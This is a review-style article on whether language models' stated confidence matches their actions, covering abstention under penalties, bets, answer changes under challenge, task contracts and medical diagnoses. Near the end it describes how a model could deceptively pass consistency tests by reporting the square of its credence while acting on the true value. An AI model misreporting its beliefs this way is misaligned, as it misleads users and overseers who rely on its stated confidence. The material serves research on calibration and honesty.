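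*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the paper, gives a real example. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have preferred o4-mini. But o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors.

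They also trace some false answers to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't work it out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, their theorem implies that a model with calibrated predictions will give false answers for at least about 20% of birthdays. Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but developers have little reason to do this if abstaining lowers the scores they publish.

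This would explain why a penalty written in a prompt has so little effect on models that have rarely been penalised for guessing, but not why models differ so much. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses rather than abstains on questions it doesn't answer correctly. In autumn 2026, the rates for leading models ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Developers can evidently limit guessing, even if the pressure to guess is widespread.

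### Confidence recorded before abstention was possible

Kumaran and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B on 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, giving each question four possible answers.

In the first phase, the models had to choose one of the four answers. The researchers recorded the token probability of the chosen answer, after calibrating it with a temperature fitted on 1,000 other questions. GPT-4o's raw probabilities were so extreme that the best temperature was 4.1. Separately, the researchers showed each model the question and its answer again and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". None of these prompts mentioned abstention, so a decision to abstain could not have influenced either measure.

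In the second phase, GPT-4o saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. It abstained 56.6% of the time, and more often when its confidence in the first phase had been low. When confidence was 10 percentage points higher, the model was about 12 percentage points less likely to abstain, and at 77% confidence it was equally likely to answer or abstain. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily a Wikipedia search found relevant text.

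Confidence was the best predictor, but it scored only 0.11 on a measure of fit where 1 is perfect. GPT-4o also gained little by abstaining. It was right on 69.1% of the questions it answered, compared with 63.7% of all questions in the first phase. If its preferred answers stayed the same, it would have been right on about 60% of the questions it declined to answer.

The third phase tested whether changing Gemma's internal activity, the lists of numbers the network computes as it processes text, would change how often it abstained. The researchers took 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred its answer to abstention and 25 on which the preference was weak, and subtracted the average activity for the second group from that for the first. They then added or subtracted this difference while Gemma responded to 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on about 28% of questions without any push,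 7.0% with the strongest push towards confidence and 66.5% with the strongest push away from it.

The experiment shows that this pattern of activity controls abstention, but it is less clear that the pattern represents confidence. The researchers chose the questions by how far the probability of the best answer exceeded that of abstention, so the pattern may partly encode a readiness to abstain. They also attribute 67% of the effect to probability moving between abstention and the answers, but Gemma always gave the option with the highest probability, so any change in whether it abstained had to involve such a movement. The link between the first two phases is better evidence that confidence matters, because there the researchers measured confidence without reference to abstention.

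In the fourth phase, the prompt told the models to judge privately how likely their answer was to be right, and to abstain if that probability was below a stated threshold. The thresholds ran from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was much too cautious. According to the rule that best fitted its choices, it would abstain half the time at 80% confidence when the threshold was only 46%, and would usually abstain at 50% confidence even when the threshold was 0%.

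Token probabilities and verbal confidence each predicted abstention independently of the other in both the second and the fourth phase. The two measures were only weakly correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.4, and verbal confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. It still helped predict whether a model would abstain, whereas in RiskEval the models' decisions seemed not to depend on it.

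### Reconciling the two results

The experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | RiskEval | Kumaran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Expert exams, science, school mathematics | Short factual questions with four answers |
| Models | Ten, some with reasoning | Four, none with reasoning |
| How to abstain | Write "ABSTAIN" | Choose option 5 |
| Tone of the prompt | Asks for the best answer | Second phase: "better to be safe than sorry" |
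| What the model is told | The penalty | Second phase: no penalty or threshold; fourth phase: the threshold |
| When confidence is recorded | In the same reply | Before abstention is an option |

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies test different things. Kumaran and colleagues' second phase tests which questions a model declines to answer, while RiskEval tests whether it declines more often when errors are penalised more heavily. A model that always abstained on the 20% of questions it was least confident about would do well on the first test and fail the second.

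GPT-4o would have lost points under RiskEval's rules as well. In the second phase, it answered 30.0% of the questions correctly and 13.4% incorrectly. At a penalty of 10, it would have scored 0.300 − 1.34 = −1.04 points per question. Always abstaining would have scored higher at any penalty above 2.24.

The fourth phase varied the threshold, and abstention rose with it. But the model only had to compare its confidence with a number in the prompt, while in RiskEval it first had to work out the threshold from the penalty (a penalty of 10 means a threshold of 91%). The choice of models and prompts also favoured a positive result. Kumaran and colleagues left out Llama 3.1 70B because it hardly ever abstained. With the prompt they used for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%, much like the models in RiskEval. They then tried 20 rewordings and kept the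 one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, varied the wording and the threshold separately. The study tested 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on short factual questions. Each prompt stated the threshold and the credit for abstaining, and half also had the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives the average share of questions on which the models abstained.

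| Prompt | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule only | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Scoring rule and the line about abstaining | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Adding one line of text raised abstention by about 70 percentage points, while making the threshold much stricter had almost no effect. Without the line, abstention fell slightly as the threshold rose. Some models declined a question at one threshold but answered it at a stricter one, which no fixed belief about the answer could justify. In the worst case, this happened on 40% of the questions.

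A coherent agent could in principle produce the flat second row if it gave nearly all its answers a probability below 0.5, because it should then abstain at all three thresholds. But such low probabilities would be far from accurate. Moon found that a program using the models' own assessments of their answers, corrected for calibration, could have answered 46% of the questions at a threshold of 0.5, with 71% of those answers right.

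Moon then told the models how likely a given answer was to be correct, so that they did not have to judge this themselves. On a scale from 0, where a model ignores the threshold, to 1, where it follows it exactly, the average was 0.037. The larger Qwen3-14B reached 0.46. Yet when it had to judge its own answers, in prompts with the added line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased its abstention rate by only 3.4 percentage points. The ability to use a probability is apparently separate from the ability to apply that skill to one's own answers.

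These results suggest that the prompt explains much of why models answered in RiskEval, which asked for a best answer, but abstained in the study by Kumaran and colleagues, which encouraged caution. The results also mean that a high abstention rate, or a low guessing rate like Gemini 4 Argon's, is not by itself evidence that a model weighs the penalty for errors.

More capable models do adjust to the penalty for errors. Kalai and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and stated the threshold with each question. All four abstained more as the threshold rose. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the prompt didn't mention the scoring and 0.18 when it did. Grok 4 improved from 0.02 to 0.22, Claude from 0.07 to 0.14 and Gemini from 0.43 to 0.46. But the models still abstained too little at penalties of 3 and 9,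 where all four scored below 0 and would have done better by always abstaining.

Training can also teach a small model to respond to the threshold, though the result is fragile. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model to abstain correctly at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At a threshold of 0.3, which it had not seen in training, it answered 17% of the questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter 0.5. A version trained on four thresholds answered less often as the threshold rose, but it went back to answering 93% of the questions when the prompt also asked it to reply in a few words.

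### Leaving the decision to the user

If a model can't be trusted to apply a threshold, its user can apply one to the stated confidence instead. How well this works depends entirely on the confidence. The Behavioral Alignment Score, which Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, introduced, measures how good the resulting decisions are. It imagines users with every possible threshold t from 0 to 1, all equally common. Each user accepts an answer if its stated confidence s is at least t, gains 1 if the answer is right and loses t/(1 − t) if it is wrong. Averaged over all users, the score for one answer is

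- s, if the answer is right
- s + ln(1 − s), if the answer is wrong

A right answer with 90% confidence scores 0.90, and a wrong one scores 0.90 − 2.30 = −1.40. At 99% confidence, a wrong answer scores −3.62. The rule deliberately penalises overconfidence more heavily, because underconfidence only deprives some users of a good answer, while overconfidence leads even the most cautious users to accept a bad one. If a model states confidence s and the true probability that its answer is right is p, its expected score is s + (1 − p)ln(1 − s), which is highest at s = p. The model therefore gets the best expected score by reporting its actual credence, as with the Brier score.

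The score differs from RiskEval because the model doesn't decide whether to answer. A model with excellent confidence estimates could therefore score highly even if it were unable to act on them.

Wu and colleagues tested twelve models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. On medical multiple-choice questions, every model had a positive score, from 0.39 to 0.76. On SimpleQA, every score was negative, from −0.48 for DeepSeek-R1 to −3.86 for GPT-4o mini, which means that users who relied on the stated confidence would on average have done worse than users who ignored the models. More accurate models tended to score higher, but on competition mathematics GPT-4o got 11.7% of the answers right and scored −5.06, while Mistral's smallest model got 5.0% right and scored −1.68.

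Ordinary calibration measures can miss a model's tendency to give wrong answers with near-certainty. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral's medium-sized model had almost the same expected calibration error, 0.68 and 0.69, but scored −2.97 and −1.26. More of Llama's wrong answers came with near-certainty. But a few such answers can dominate the score. A single wrong answer at 99.99% confidence scores −8.2, enough to cancel eight right answers given with full confidence. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) attributes the large negative scores of two common confidence measures to this effect, because both gave nearly maximal confidence to failed attempts.

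When Wu and colleagues asked the models for three answers with a probability for each and kept the most likely one, Llama's score on SimpleQA rose from −2.97 to −0.25 with little change in accuracy. Correcting the original confidence with a formula fitted on other questions instead raised the score to 0.024. But Llama answered 19.4% of these questions correctly, and giving every answer a confidence of 19.4% would have scored 0.020. The corrected confidence no longer misled users, but it could hardly help them tell which answers to accept.

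## Stated probabilities compared with bets and diagnoses

Besides letting models decline to answer, researchers have had them place bets, defend their answers, take on paid work and diagnose patients, and compared these choices with the probabilities the same models stated. Some models bet against their own forecasts, while others chose almost perfectly in line with the probabilities they stated. This difference is partly due to how the experimenters collected the probabilities and the choices.

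### Bets against the market

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested how language models update their probabilities and whether the models act on those probabilities. Their paper, first titled *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, is now titled *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*.

The updating task was about diabetes risk. The researchers compared the probability a model stated after receiving new evidence with the one Bayes' theorem gives from the model's own prior. In the worst case, the two differed by 30% on average.

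The betting task used three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small) and four commercial ones (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash). To check that the models understood betting, the researchers first gave each one $100 to bet on a fair coin. The market price of heads, which is its implied probability, was 0.25 or 0.75. At 0.25, a dollar spent on heads returns two dollars on average, so a bettor maximising average wealth should stake all $100 on heads. A bettor maximising the average logarithm of wealth, which gives large losses more weight, should stake only a third. In general, when the market price m of an outcome is below the bettor's credence p, this second bettor stakes a share (p − m)/(1 − m) of the money on it.

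GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet the right amount every time. Gemma was the only model that chose the wrong side, and it once put all its money on tails when heads was the better bet.

The main test used 366 Metaculus questions, all opened after the models' training data ended. In one prompt, the researchers obtained the model's probability, either as a stated number or from the token probabilities of "T" and "F". In another, they gave the model the market's probability and asked it to bet in line with its beliefs. No model chose the side favoured by its own probability more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models chose the other side most of the time. With the logarithmic goal, never betting would have brought most models closer to the bets implied by their own probabilities.

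The sides the models chose under the two goals had a correlation of about 0.9, so the bets weren't random. There are also two less dramatic explanations for the gap. The first is that the model sees the market price only when it bets, and that price is evidence. If the model adopts the market's probability as its own, neither side has an expected gain, so its choice of side means little. This could explain small bets on the wrong side, but not large ones.

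The other explanation is that a model may bet on the likelier outcome instead of the underpriced one. Suppose it gives an event a probability of 0.6 and the market price implies 0.8. It should bet against the event, because a "no" ticket costs 0.20 and is worth 0.40 by the model's own probability. A model that bets on the likelier outcome will choose "yes". The coin toss couldn't reveal this mistake, since neither side of a fair coin is likelier. The mistake would still be a failure of action consistency, but the cause would be a poor grasp of odds.

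Another experiment avoids this problem because it has no prices. The models answered trivia questions and could call a search tool. The prompt described the tool as reliably correct and told the models to use it only if they were unsure. Pal and colleagues measured whether models answered without searching more often as their confidence rose, which didn't require them to assume a particular threshold for "unsure". Scores could range from −1 to 1, and most were positive but moderate. Llama's token probabilities and Mistral's stated confidence had almost no relation to when these models searched.

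Better calibration did not reliably bring better action consistency. The correlation between the two averaged 0.17 across the experiments, compared with 0.51 between accuracy and action consistency. Both figures are imprecise because they are based on seven models. Token probabilities had a much higher expected calibration error than stated confidence (0.428 versus 0.127), yet they matched the models' actions slightly better.

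### Standing by an answer

*Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?*, a paper from the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, proposes a minimal standard for how a model should respond when a user doubts its answer. On average, the model should not abandon its answer more often when its confidence is high than when it is low. Some models abandon their answers easily and others rarely do, and either may suit a given task.

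Pal and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with questions about program output, short facts, graduate-level science and school mathematics. After each answer, they challenged the model with a message such as "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect" and recorded whether it kept its answer. The consistency scores in the table use token probabilities. A score of 1 means the model kept its answer more often at every step up in confidence, and 0 means there was no relation between confidence and keeping the answer.

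| Model | Answers kept | Right answers kept more often than wrong ones by | Consistency, first answer right | Consistency, first answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.9% | 16.5 points | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 66.1% | 8.1 points | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.6% | 33.6 points | 0.55 | −0.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.5% | 14.6 points | 0.63 | 0.43 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the seven models at keeping right answers and dropping wrong ones. But when its first answer was wrong, its confidence was unrelated to whether it backed down when challenged. Whether it backed down was therefore evidence about whether the answer was right, beyond what the measured confidence provided. One possible reason is that a challenge makes the model work through the question again, which may catch a mistake, while the confidence score describes only the first attempt.

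Kumaran (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, offers another explanation, based on tests of Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview. Choosing an answer made these models more confident in it, and therefore less likely to change it. They also gave far more weight to advice that contradicted their answer than to advice that supported it, in a way that departs from Bayesian updating. When a model is challenged, these two biases act in opposite directions, and the model's original confidence may have little influence on which one prevails.

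However, in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), models with lower initial confidence changed their answers sooner over several rounds of persuasion. For answers that eventually changed, confidence averaged 4.2 out of 5 at the start and fell in every round until the change.

Prompts can strengthen the link. When Pal and colleagues told the three open models to add a percentage confidence to each answer, the consistency score based on repeated sampling rose by 0.19. Telling them to hold on to confident beliefs and be flexible about the others raised it by 0.12. A stated percentage stays in the conversation, so it is part of the model's input when the challenge arrives.

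### Accepting work at a stated chance of success

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, reached a much more favourable conclusion about whether models act consistently with their stated probabilities. They first asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 Python programming tasks, and separately had them try. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Stronger Claude models were steadily less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

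Overconfidence depends partly on the difficulty of the test. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) also found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that models' confidence exceeds their accuracy on average. The gap was largest on hard tests, and the models were substantially underconfident on easy ones.

In the second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine contracts, each for one programming task. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one lost $1. The model could solve half the tasks, so the expected profit was zero whether it accepted every contract or declined every one. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it submitted a solution, it learned the result before the next offer. There were 512 series, one for every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks.

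The models responded very differently to failure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half of the contracts by the fifth offer, which is the ideal share, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost nothing. Sonnet became more selective without getting better at recognising which tasks it could do, and selectivity alone can be profitable. If a model accepts only the half of the contracts it rates highest and succeeds on 70% of them, it earns $0.40 per accepted contract.

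Even after repeated failures, every model's average estimate of its chance of success was above 50%. Barkan and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the models' decisions were approximately rational given those inflated estimates. To test this, they first grouped the contracts by the model's profit so far and found the threshold in each group that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. Nearly all decisions fitted these thresholds.

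They then calculated how much each model must value money for its thresholds to make sense. At the threshold, an agent is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

Here p is the threshold, w is the profit so far in dollars, and u(w) is the value the agent places on that profit. Set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. If the threshold is 0.8 at a profit of zero, then 0.8 + 0.2 × u(−1) = 0, so u(−1) = −4. Losing a dollar is four times as bad for this agent as gaining one is good. The calculated values always rose with profit, as they should for a rational agent. By this measure, all the models were averse to risk.

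A model could not have failed the test in the second step, so the case for rationality rests on the thresholds. The equation can be rearranged so that p times the value of the next dollar equals (1 − p) times the value of the last one. If one dollar has positive value, every other dollar must too, whatever the thresholds are. But a good fit to a threshold may not show rationality either, since a model that accepts 95% of its contracts will fit a threshold of zero 95% of the time, whatever chances it states.

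Risk aversion is also only one possible explanation for a high threshold. The prompt instructed the models to maximise profit, which requires accepting any contract with a chance of success above 50%. A model that accepts a contract only when its stated probability of success is above 80% may be averse to losses. It may also be following the prompt's advice to decline when not confident, or it may state 80% when the credence that guides its decision is nearer to 50%. An experimenter who doesn't know the model's values can't use its choices to distinguish between these explanations, because different combinations of credences and values can produce the same choices.

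The format also helped the models look consistent. In each reply, the model stated the chance of success and then its decision on the same line, so it could read its own number before deciding, which it could not do in the betting experiment. The stakes also never changed, so the experiment did not test whether models respond to a higher penalty. Wang and colleagues found that they largely fail to do so.

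In a third experiment, models tried to fix bugs in real software over up to 70 steps and estimated their chance of success after each step. An overconfident agent that understands its evidence should meet more setbacks than it expects and so lose confidence on average. The Claude Sonnet models instead became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. Models that reasoned before each step did no better than the others.

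### Testing a belief without knowing the payoffs

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, by Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), addresses the problem that an agent's values are unknown. A doctor who treats at a 10% risk of disease and one who waits until 60% may assign a patient the same probability of disease but disagree about how harmful it would be to miss it. Yamin and colleagues therefore identified two conditions that every reasonable agent must meet, whatever it values, if it acts on the probability it states.

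**The action must carry no information about the truth beyond what the stated probability conveys.** Suppose a doctor says that each of 100 patients has a 50% chance of heart disease, and 50 of them have it. The stated probabilities are perfectly calibrated. But the doctor diagnoses the disease in 50 of the patients, and 40 of those have it, while only 10 of the other 50 do. A doctor with the same credence in every case would have had no basis for picking out the sick patients, so this doctor knows more than the stated probabilities convey.

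No set of payoffs can explain such a pattern. An agent's values may determine what it does at a credence of 50%, and it may even choose at random, but its choice at that credence can't depend on which patients are ill. The argument also covers agents that dislike losses or distort probabilities when they decide. To measure how large a failure is, the researchers predict the disease from the stated probability alone and then from the probability and the action together. In the example, adding the action reduces the average squared error by 36%, from 0.25 to 0.16.

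**Choices must shift in one direction as the stated probability rises.** With only two options, this means that one of them becomes steadily more common. With more options, each action a gets a value d(a), which is how much better the action is when the disease is present than when it is absent. The average of these values, weighted by how often the agent chooses each action, must not fall as the probability rises. These invented figures satisfy the condition:

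| Stated probability | Diagnose the disease (d = 1) | Defer (d = 0.6) | Rule it out (d = 0) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 20% | 70% | 0.22 |
| Middle | 20% | 50% | 30% | 0.50 |
| High | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.78 |

The researchers don't know the values, so a program searches for the set that makes the smallest step between neighbouring groups as large as possible. Here that step is 0.28. The model passes strictly if the step is positive and weakly if it is zero. If it is negative, no set of values is consistent with the choices. With only two options, the step would be negative if a model diagnosed the disease in 20% of the low group, 50% of the middle group and 30% of the high group, and ruled it out in the rest.

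This test is lenient because it assumes nothing about payoffs. A model that diagnosed the disease less often as its stated probability rose would pass strictly, because its choices would fit an agent with perverse values. A model that ignored its probabilities and chose at random would pass weakly.

Yamin and colleagues prove that the two conditions are also sufficient. If a model meets both, some agent that holds the stated probabilities as its real credences and roughly maximises some payoff would produce exactly the same data. Without payoffs or access to the model's internal activity, no further test on the same task could distinguish the model from that agent.

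### Sixteen failures of unequal size

The researchers applied both tests to four medical questions. One was whether a patient had structural heart disease, given details such as age, sex and heart-trace results. Another was whether a person had diabetes or prediabetes, based on a large telephone survey. The other two concerned fever and colic in children, and used statistical models built by an expert in paediatrics. The researchers asked for a probability in one session and a decision in another, so the model could not see the probability it had given. In the decision session, they asked the model whether it felt able to decide and what it would choose if it had to. They counted a "no" to the first of these questions as deferring.

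They ran 200 cases for each question, with five repetitions, on DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning. That makes 16 pairs of a question and a model setting.

| Model setting | Reduction in prediction error from knowing the action (95% interval) | Strict passes on the second condition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% (1.3 to 8.5) | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% (−4.8 to 15.1) | 3 of 4 |
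| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% (−1.2 to 13.5) | 2 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% (6.1 to 24.3) | 2 of 4 |

All 16 pairs failed the first condition in a statistical test for any remaining link between action and disease, but the failures varied greatly in size. Knowing the action clearly improved predictions in only 8 of the 16 pairs, including all four on heart disease. On diabetes, it reduced the error by about 30% for Llama and made almost no difference for the other three settings. The ranking of the models is uncertain because the intervals overlap.

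Recalibrating the stated probabilities did not help. It gives all patients with the same stated probability the same new one, so it can't distinguish between them.

A model can fail because its stated probabilities are noisy, even if it isn't holding anything back. Stated probabilities for the same patient, obtained with the same prompt, had an average standard deviation of about 0.10. Suppose a model's credences are accurate, at 0.4 for half of the patients and 0.6 for the rest, but each probability it states is randomly 0.1 too high or too low. Half of the patients given 0.5 then come from each group. If the model diagnoses only patients for whom its credence is 0.6, its diagnoses separate the two groups even where its stated probabilities are the same, although it has reported as honestly as its noise allows. Rounding can have the same effect.

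The theory also assumes that payoffs depend only on the action and on whether the patient is ill. A doctor might reasonably be more willing to defer when a patient is old. If older patients are also more often ill, the doctor's actions would predict the disease even if the doctor reported probabilities honestly. Yamin and colleagues chose this restriction because if payoffs could depend on every detail of a case, any behaviour would count as rational.

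The models did better on the second condition. Nine pairs passed it strictly, six were compatible with at least a weak pass, and one, Llama on fever, violated it by a small margin. None of the strict passes was on diabetes, but in most of the other cases the models' choices moved with their stated probabilities. This is a better result than in the betting experiment, which also used separate sessions. Part of the reason may be that a diagnosis requires no comparison with a market price.

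The researchers also checked whether the stated probabilities depended on the purpose of the question, by telling the models they would be scored by squared error. GPT-5's and DeepSeek's answers changed about as much as they did when the question was asked again. Llama's answers moved by 0.22, more than twice its ordinary variation, so it is unclear which of its two sets of probabilities its decisions should follow.

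### Consistent actions with incoherent probabilities

Finally, the researchers tested whether the models' probabilities followed the law of total probability. They withheld one attribute of the patient and asked about each of its possible values. The models' errors were typically much larger than those of a standard statistical predictor trained on the true probabilities. No model was consistently the most coherent, and models that did well on the tests of action did not necessarily do well on this one.

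An agent can have action consistency without coherence because it can act on its stated probabilities even when they contradict each other, as the imaginary Model A did with its umbrella. Four model settings are too few to measure how strongly the two properties are related, but the study does show that researchers can't use a test of one as a substitute for a test of the other.

Passing every test of action would not prove that a model reports its real credences. Yamin and colleagues describe a pass as closer to failing to refute the report than to confirming it, and they note that a sophisticated agent could pass the tests deceptively. For example, a model could always state the square of its credence, reporting 0.81 for 0.9 and 0.25 for 0.5, while basing its decisions on the true figures. Each stated number would correspond to exactly one credence, so the action would add no information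 and the first condition would hold. The stated number would also rise whenever the credence did, which satisfies the second condition. The model would therefore pass both tests while understating every risk between 0 and 1. Comparing its numbers with the patients' actual diagnoses could show that they were too low, but not whether the model was lying or mistaken.

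## One hidden degree of belief behind sixteen different answers

The experiments on bets and diagnoses each treat one answer, usually a stated probability, as the model's degree of belief and compare the model's choices with that answer. But a single answer may be a poor measurement. Someone who says "70% sure" on Monday and "60% sure" on Tuesday may have had the same vague opinion on both days. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, instead ask a language model sixteen questions about the same case, infer one hidden degree of belief from some of the answers, and test how well it predicts the others.

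Suppose a model recommends screening a patient for kidney disease when told to screen if the chance of disease is at least 5% or 10%, but not when the threshold is 20% or 33%. A degree of belief between 10% and 20% would explain all four decisions. With that belief, the model should also state a probability of about 15% when asked in another prompt, and turn down a bet at even odds that the patient has the disease. If it states 60% instead, no single number fits all its answers well.

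### A curve for each question

Let z be the hidden degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1. For each yes-or-no question, the chance that the model answers "yes" follows a logistic curve in the log-odds of z:

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z

The researchers estimate α and β separately for each question, and require β to be positive so that "yes" becomes more likely as the belief rises. The model's threshold is the value of z at which the right-hand side is zero and both answers are equally likely. With a threshold of 20% and β = 2, the model says "yes" 16% of the time when z is 10%, and 80% of the time when z is one third. With β = 10, it says "yes" less than 0.1% and 99.9% of the time, respectively. As β increases, the model's choices go from depending only loosely on the belief to following a nearly strict threshold.

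The stated probabilities scatter around the hidden number, z, and average to it. This fixes the scale of z, which the choices alone could not do. Given z, the answers are independent of each other, so whatever they have in common must come from z.

Without such restrictions the exercise would show nothing, because a single real number can encode any behaviour; its digits could list the sixteen answers. Smolin and Wilder take their restrictions from the two conditions in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*: a belief should contain everything the choices reveal about the truth, and choices should shift in one direction as the belief gets stronger.

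### Patients, werewolves and survey experiments

The study covers three domains with 500 cases each. In the first, the model reads a profile of a patient from a US health survey, with details such as age, weight and diabetes, and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. The second uses transcripts of Werewolf, a party game in which players try to identify the werewolves hidden among them. The model sees what one innocent player could see and judges whether another player is a werewolf. In the third, it reads what participants saw in the two conditions of a social science experiment and judges whether condition A produced a higher average response than condition B.

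Three of the sixteen questions ask how likely the event is. The model gives a number, picks one of five ranges, or chooses from a scale between "very unlikely" and "very likely". The other thirteen ask for a decision. One is a plain choice, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining twelve come in three framings, each with four levels:

| Act if the probability is at least | Bet: gain if true, against a loss of 1 if false | Cost of a missed case, if a false alarm costs 1 |
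|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 2 | 2 |
| 20% | 4 | 4 |
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 5% | 19 | 19 |

Each row describes one decision in three ways. In the second row, the bet loses 1 if the patient is healthy and gains 4 if the patient is ill, so the decision threshold C/(C + B) is 1/(1 + 4) = 20%. In the third column, screening a healthy patient costs 1 and screening a sick one avoids a cost of 4, so the threshold is again 20%. A model that maximizes average payoff should switch at the same degree of belief in all three framings, although only the first gives the threshold directly.

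Smolin and Wilder tested nine models: three sizes of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. In every prompt, they asked the model to reason before answering. They kept only cases in which a program could read all sixteen answers. This removed 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama but few or none for most other models. They used about a fifth of the cases for the final test.

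### Predicting answers from other answers

In the main test, the researchers inferred z from the three likelihood questions and used it to predict all thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by the concordance index, a version of the AUROC that also works for answers with more than two values. For the capable models, the index was between about 0.8 and 0.95, and z explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The weaker models scored much lower. Their choices rose gradually and noisily with z, while the strongest models' choices changed almost abruptly at a threshold.

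The concordance index measures only order. A model that always acted at twice the instructed threshold could still score 1, because the fitted α would absorb the error. A second test was stricter. Here the researchers used the same α and β for all three framings and put the instructed threshold into the formula:

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × (log-odds of z − log-odds of the instructed threshold)

The researchers fitted this formula on two of the three framings, or two of the three domains, and used it to predict the third. In the hardest version they did both at once, for example using thresholds and costs from medicine and Werewolf to predict bets on social science experiments. For the most capable models, the AUROC was still close to 1 and the formula explained about 60% to 80% of the variation. Weaker models were much less predictable than when the researchers fitted a separate curve to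 each question.

This transfer is the most impressive result in the paper, because a good fit within one format is easier to get. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a single ranking of outcomes predicted 94% of seven models' held-out choices between pairs of outcomes, yet the paper reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour. Smolin and Wilder's three framings are similar, though, since each is a two-option question about the same event with the terms written into the prompt.

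For the best models, a single stated probability recovered over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers together, measured as concordance above chance. For instance, if the full set of answers gives a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability alone gives 0.87, the share is 0.37/0.40, or about 93%, because chance is 0.50. In weaker models, the stated probability was a significantly worse summary. If a weaker model's choices disagree with its stated probability, that number may therefore be a poor measure of its belief. This explanation is less plausible for a strong model.

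### Thresholds that move with the framing

A model's choices can be predictable without following the instructions, so Smolin and Wilder calculated the belief at which each model switched actions and compared it with the threshold in the prompt. They show results for Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.6 Terra. Terra came closest to the instructed thresholds, and its switching point hardly changed with the framing. The two weaker models switched at different beliefs in different framings, and models often needed a higher belief to accept a bet than to take the equivalent action in another framing.

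Suppose the prompt states a 20% threshold, and a model recommends screening when its belief is above 25% but accepts the equivalent bet only when its belief is above 45%. If its belief for a patient is 35%, it recommends screening and refuses the bet. The two answers contradict each other if they are read as statements about one probability, but an observer who knows both thresholds can still predict them from the same z. Smolin and Wilder conclude that even weaker models can be usefully described as having degrees of belief, though the models don't necessarily hold them as probabilities.

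This description is reasonable but generous, because it treats what earlier experiments counted as incoherence as a difference in thresholds. Some of the shift may not be an error. As the researchers note, a higher threshold for bets could reflect risk aversion. Inflated stated probabilities would also make a model's thresholds look too high, since the stated numbers set the scale of z. But this would happen in every framing, so it can't explain the differences between them.

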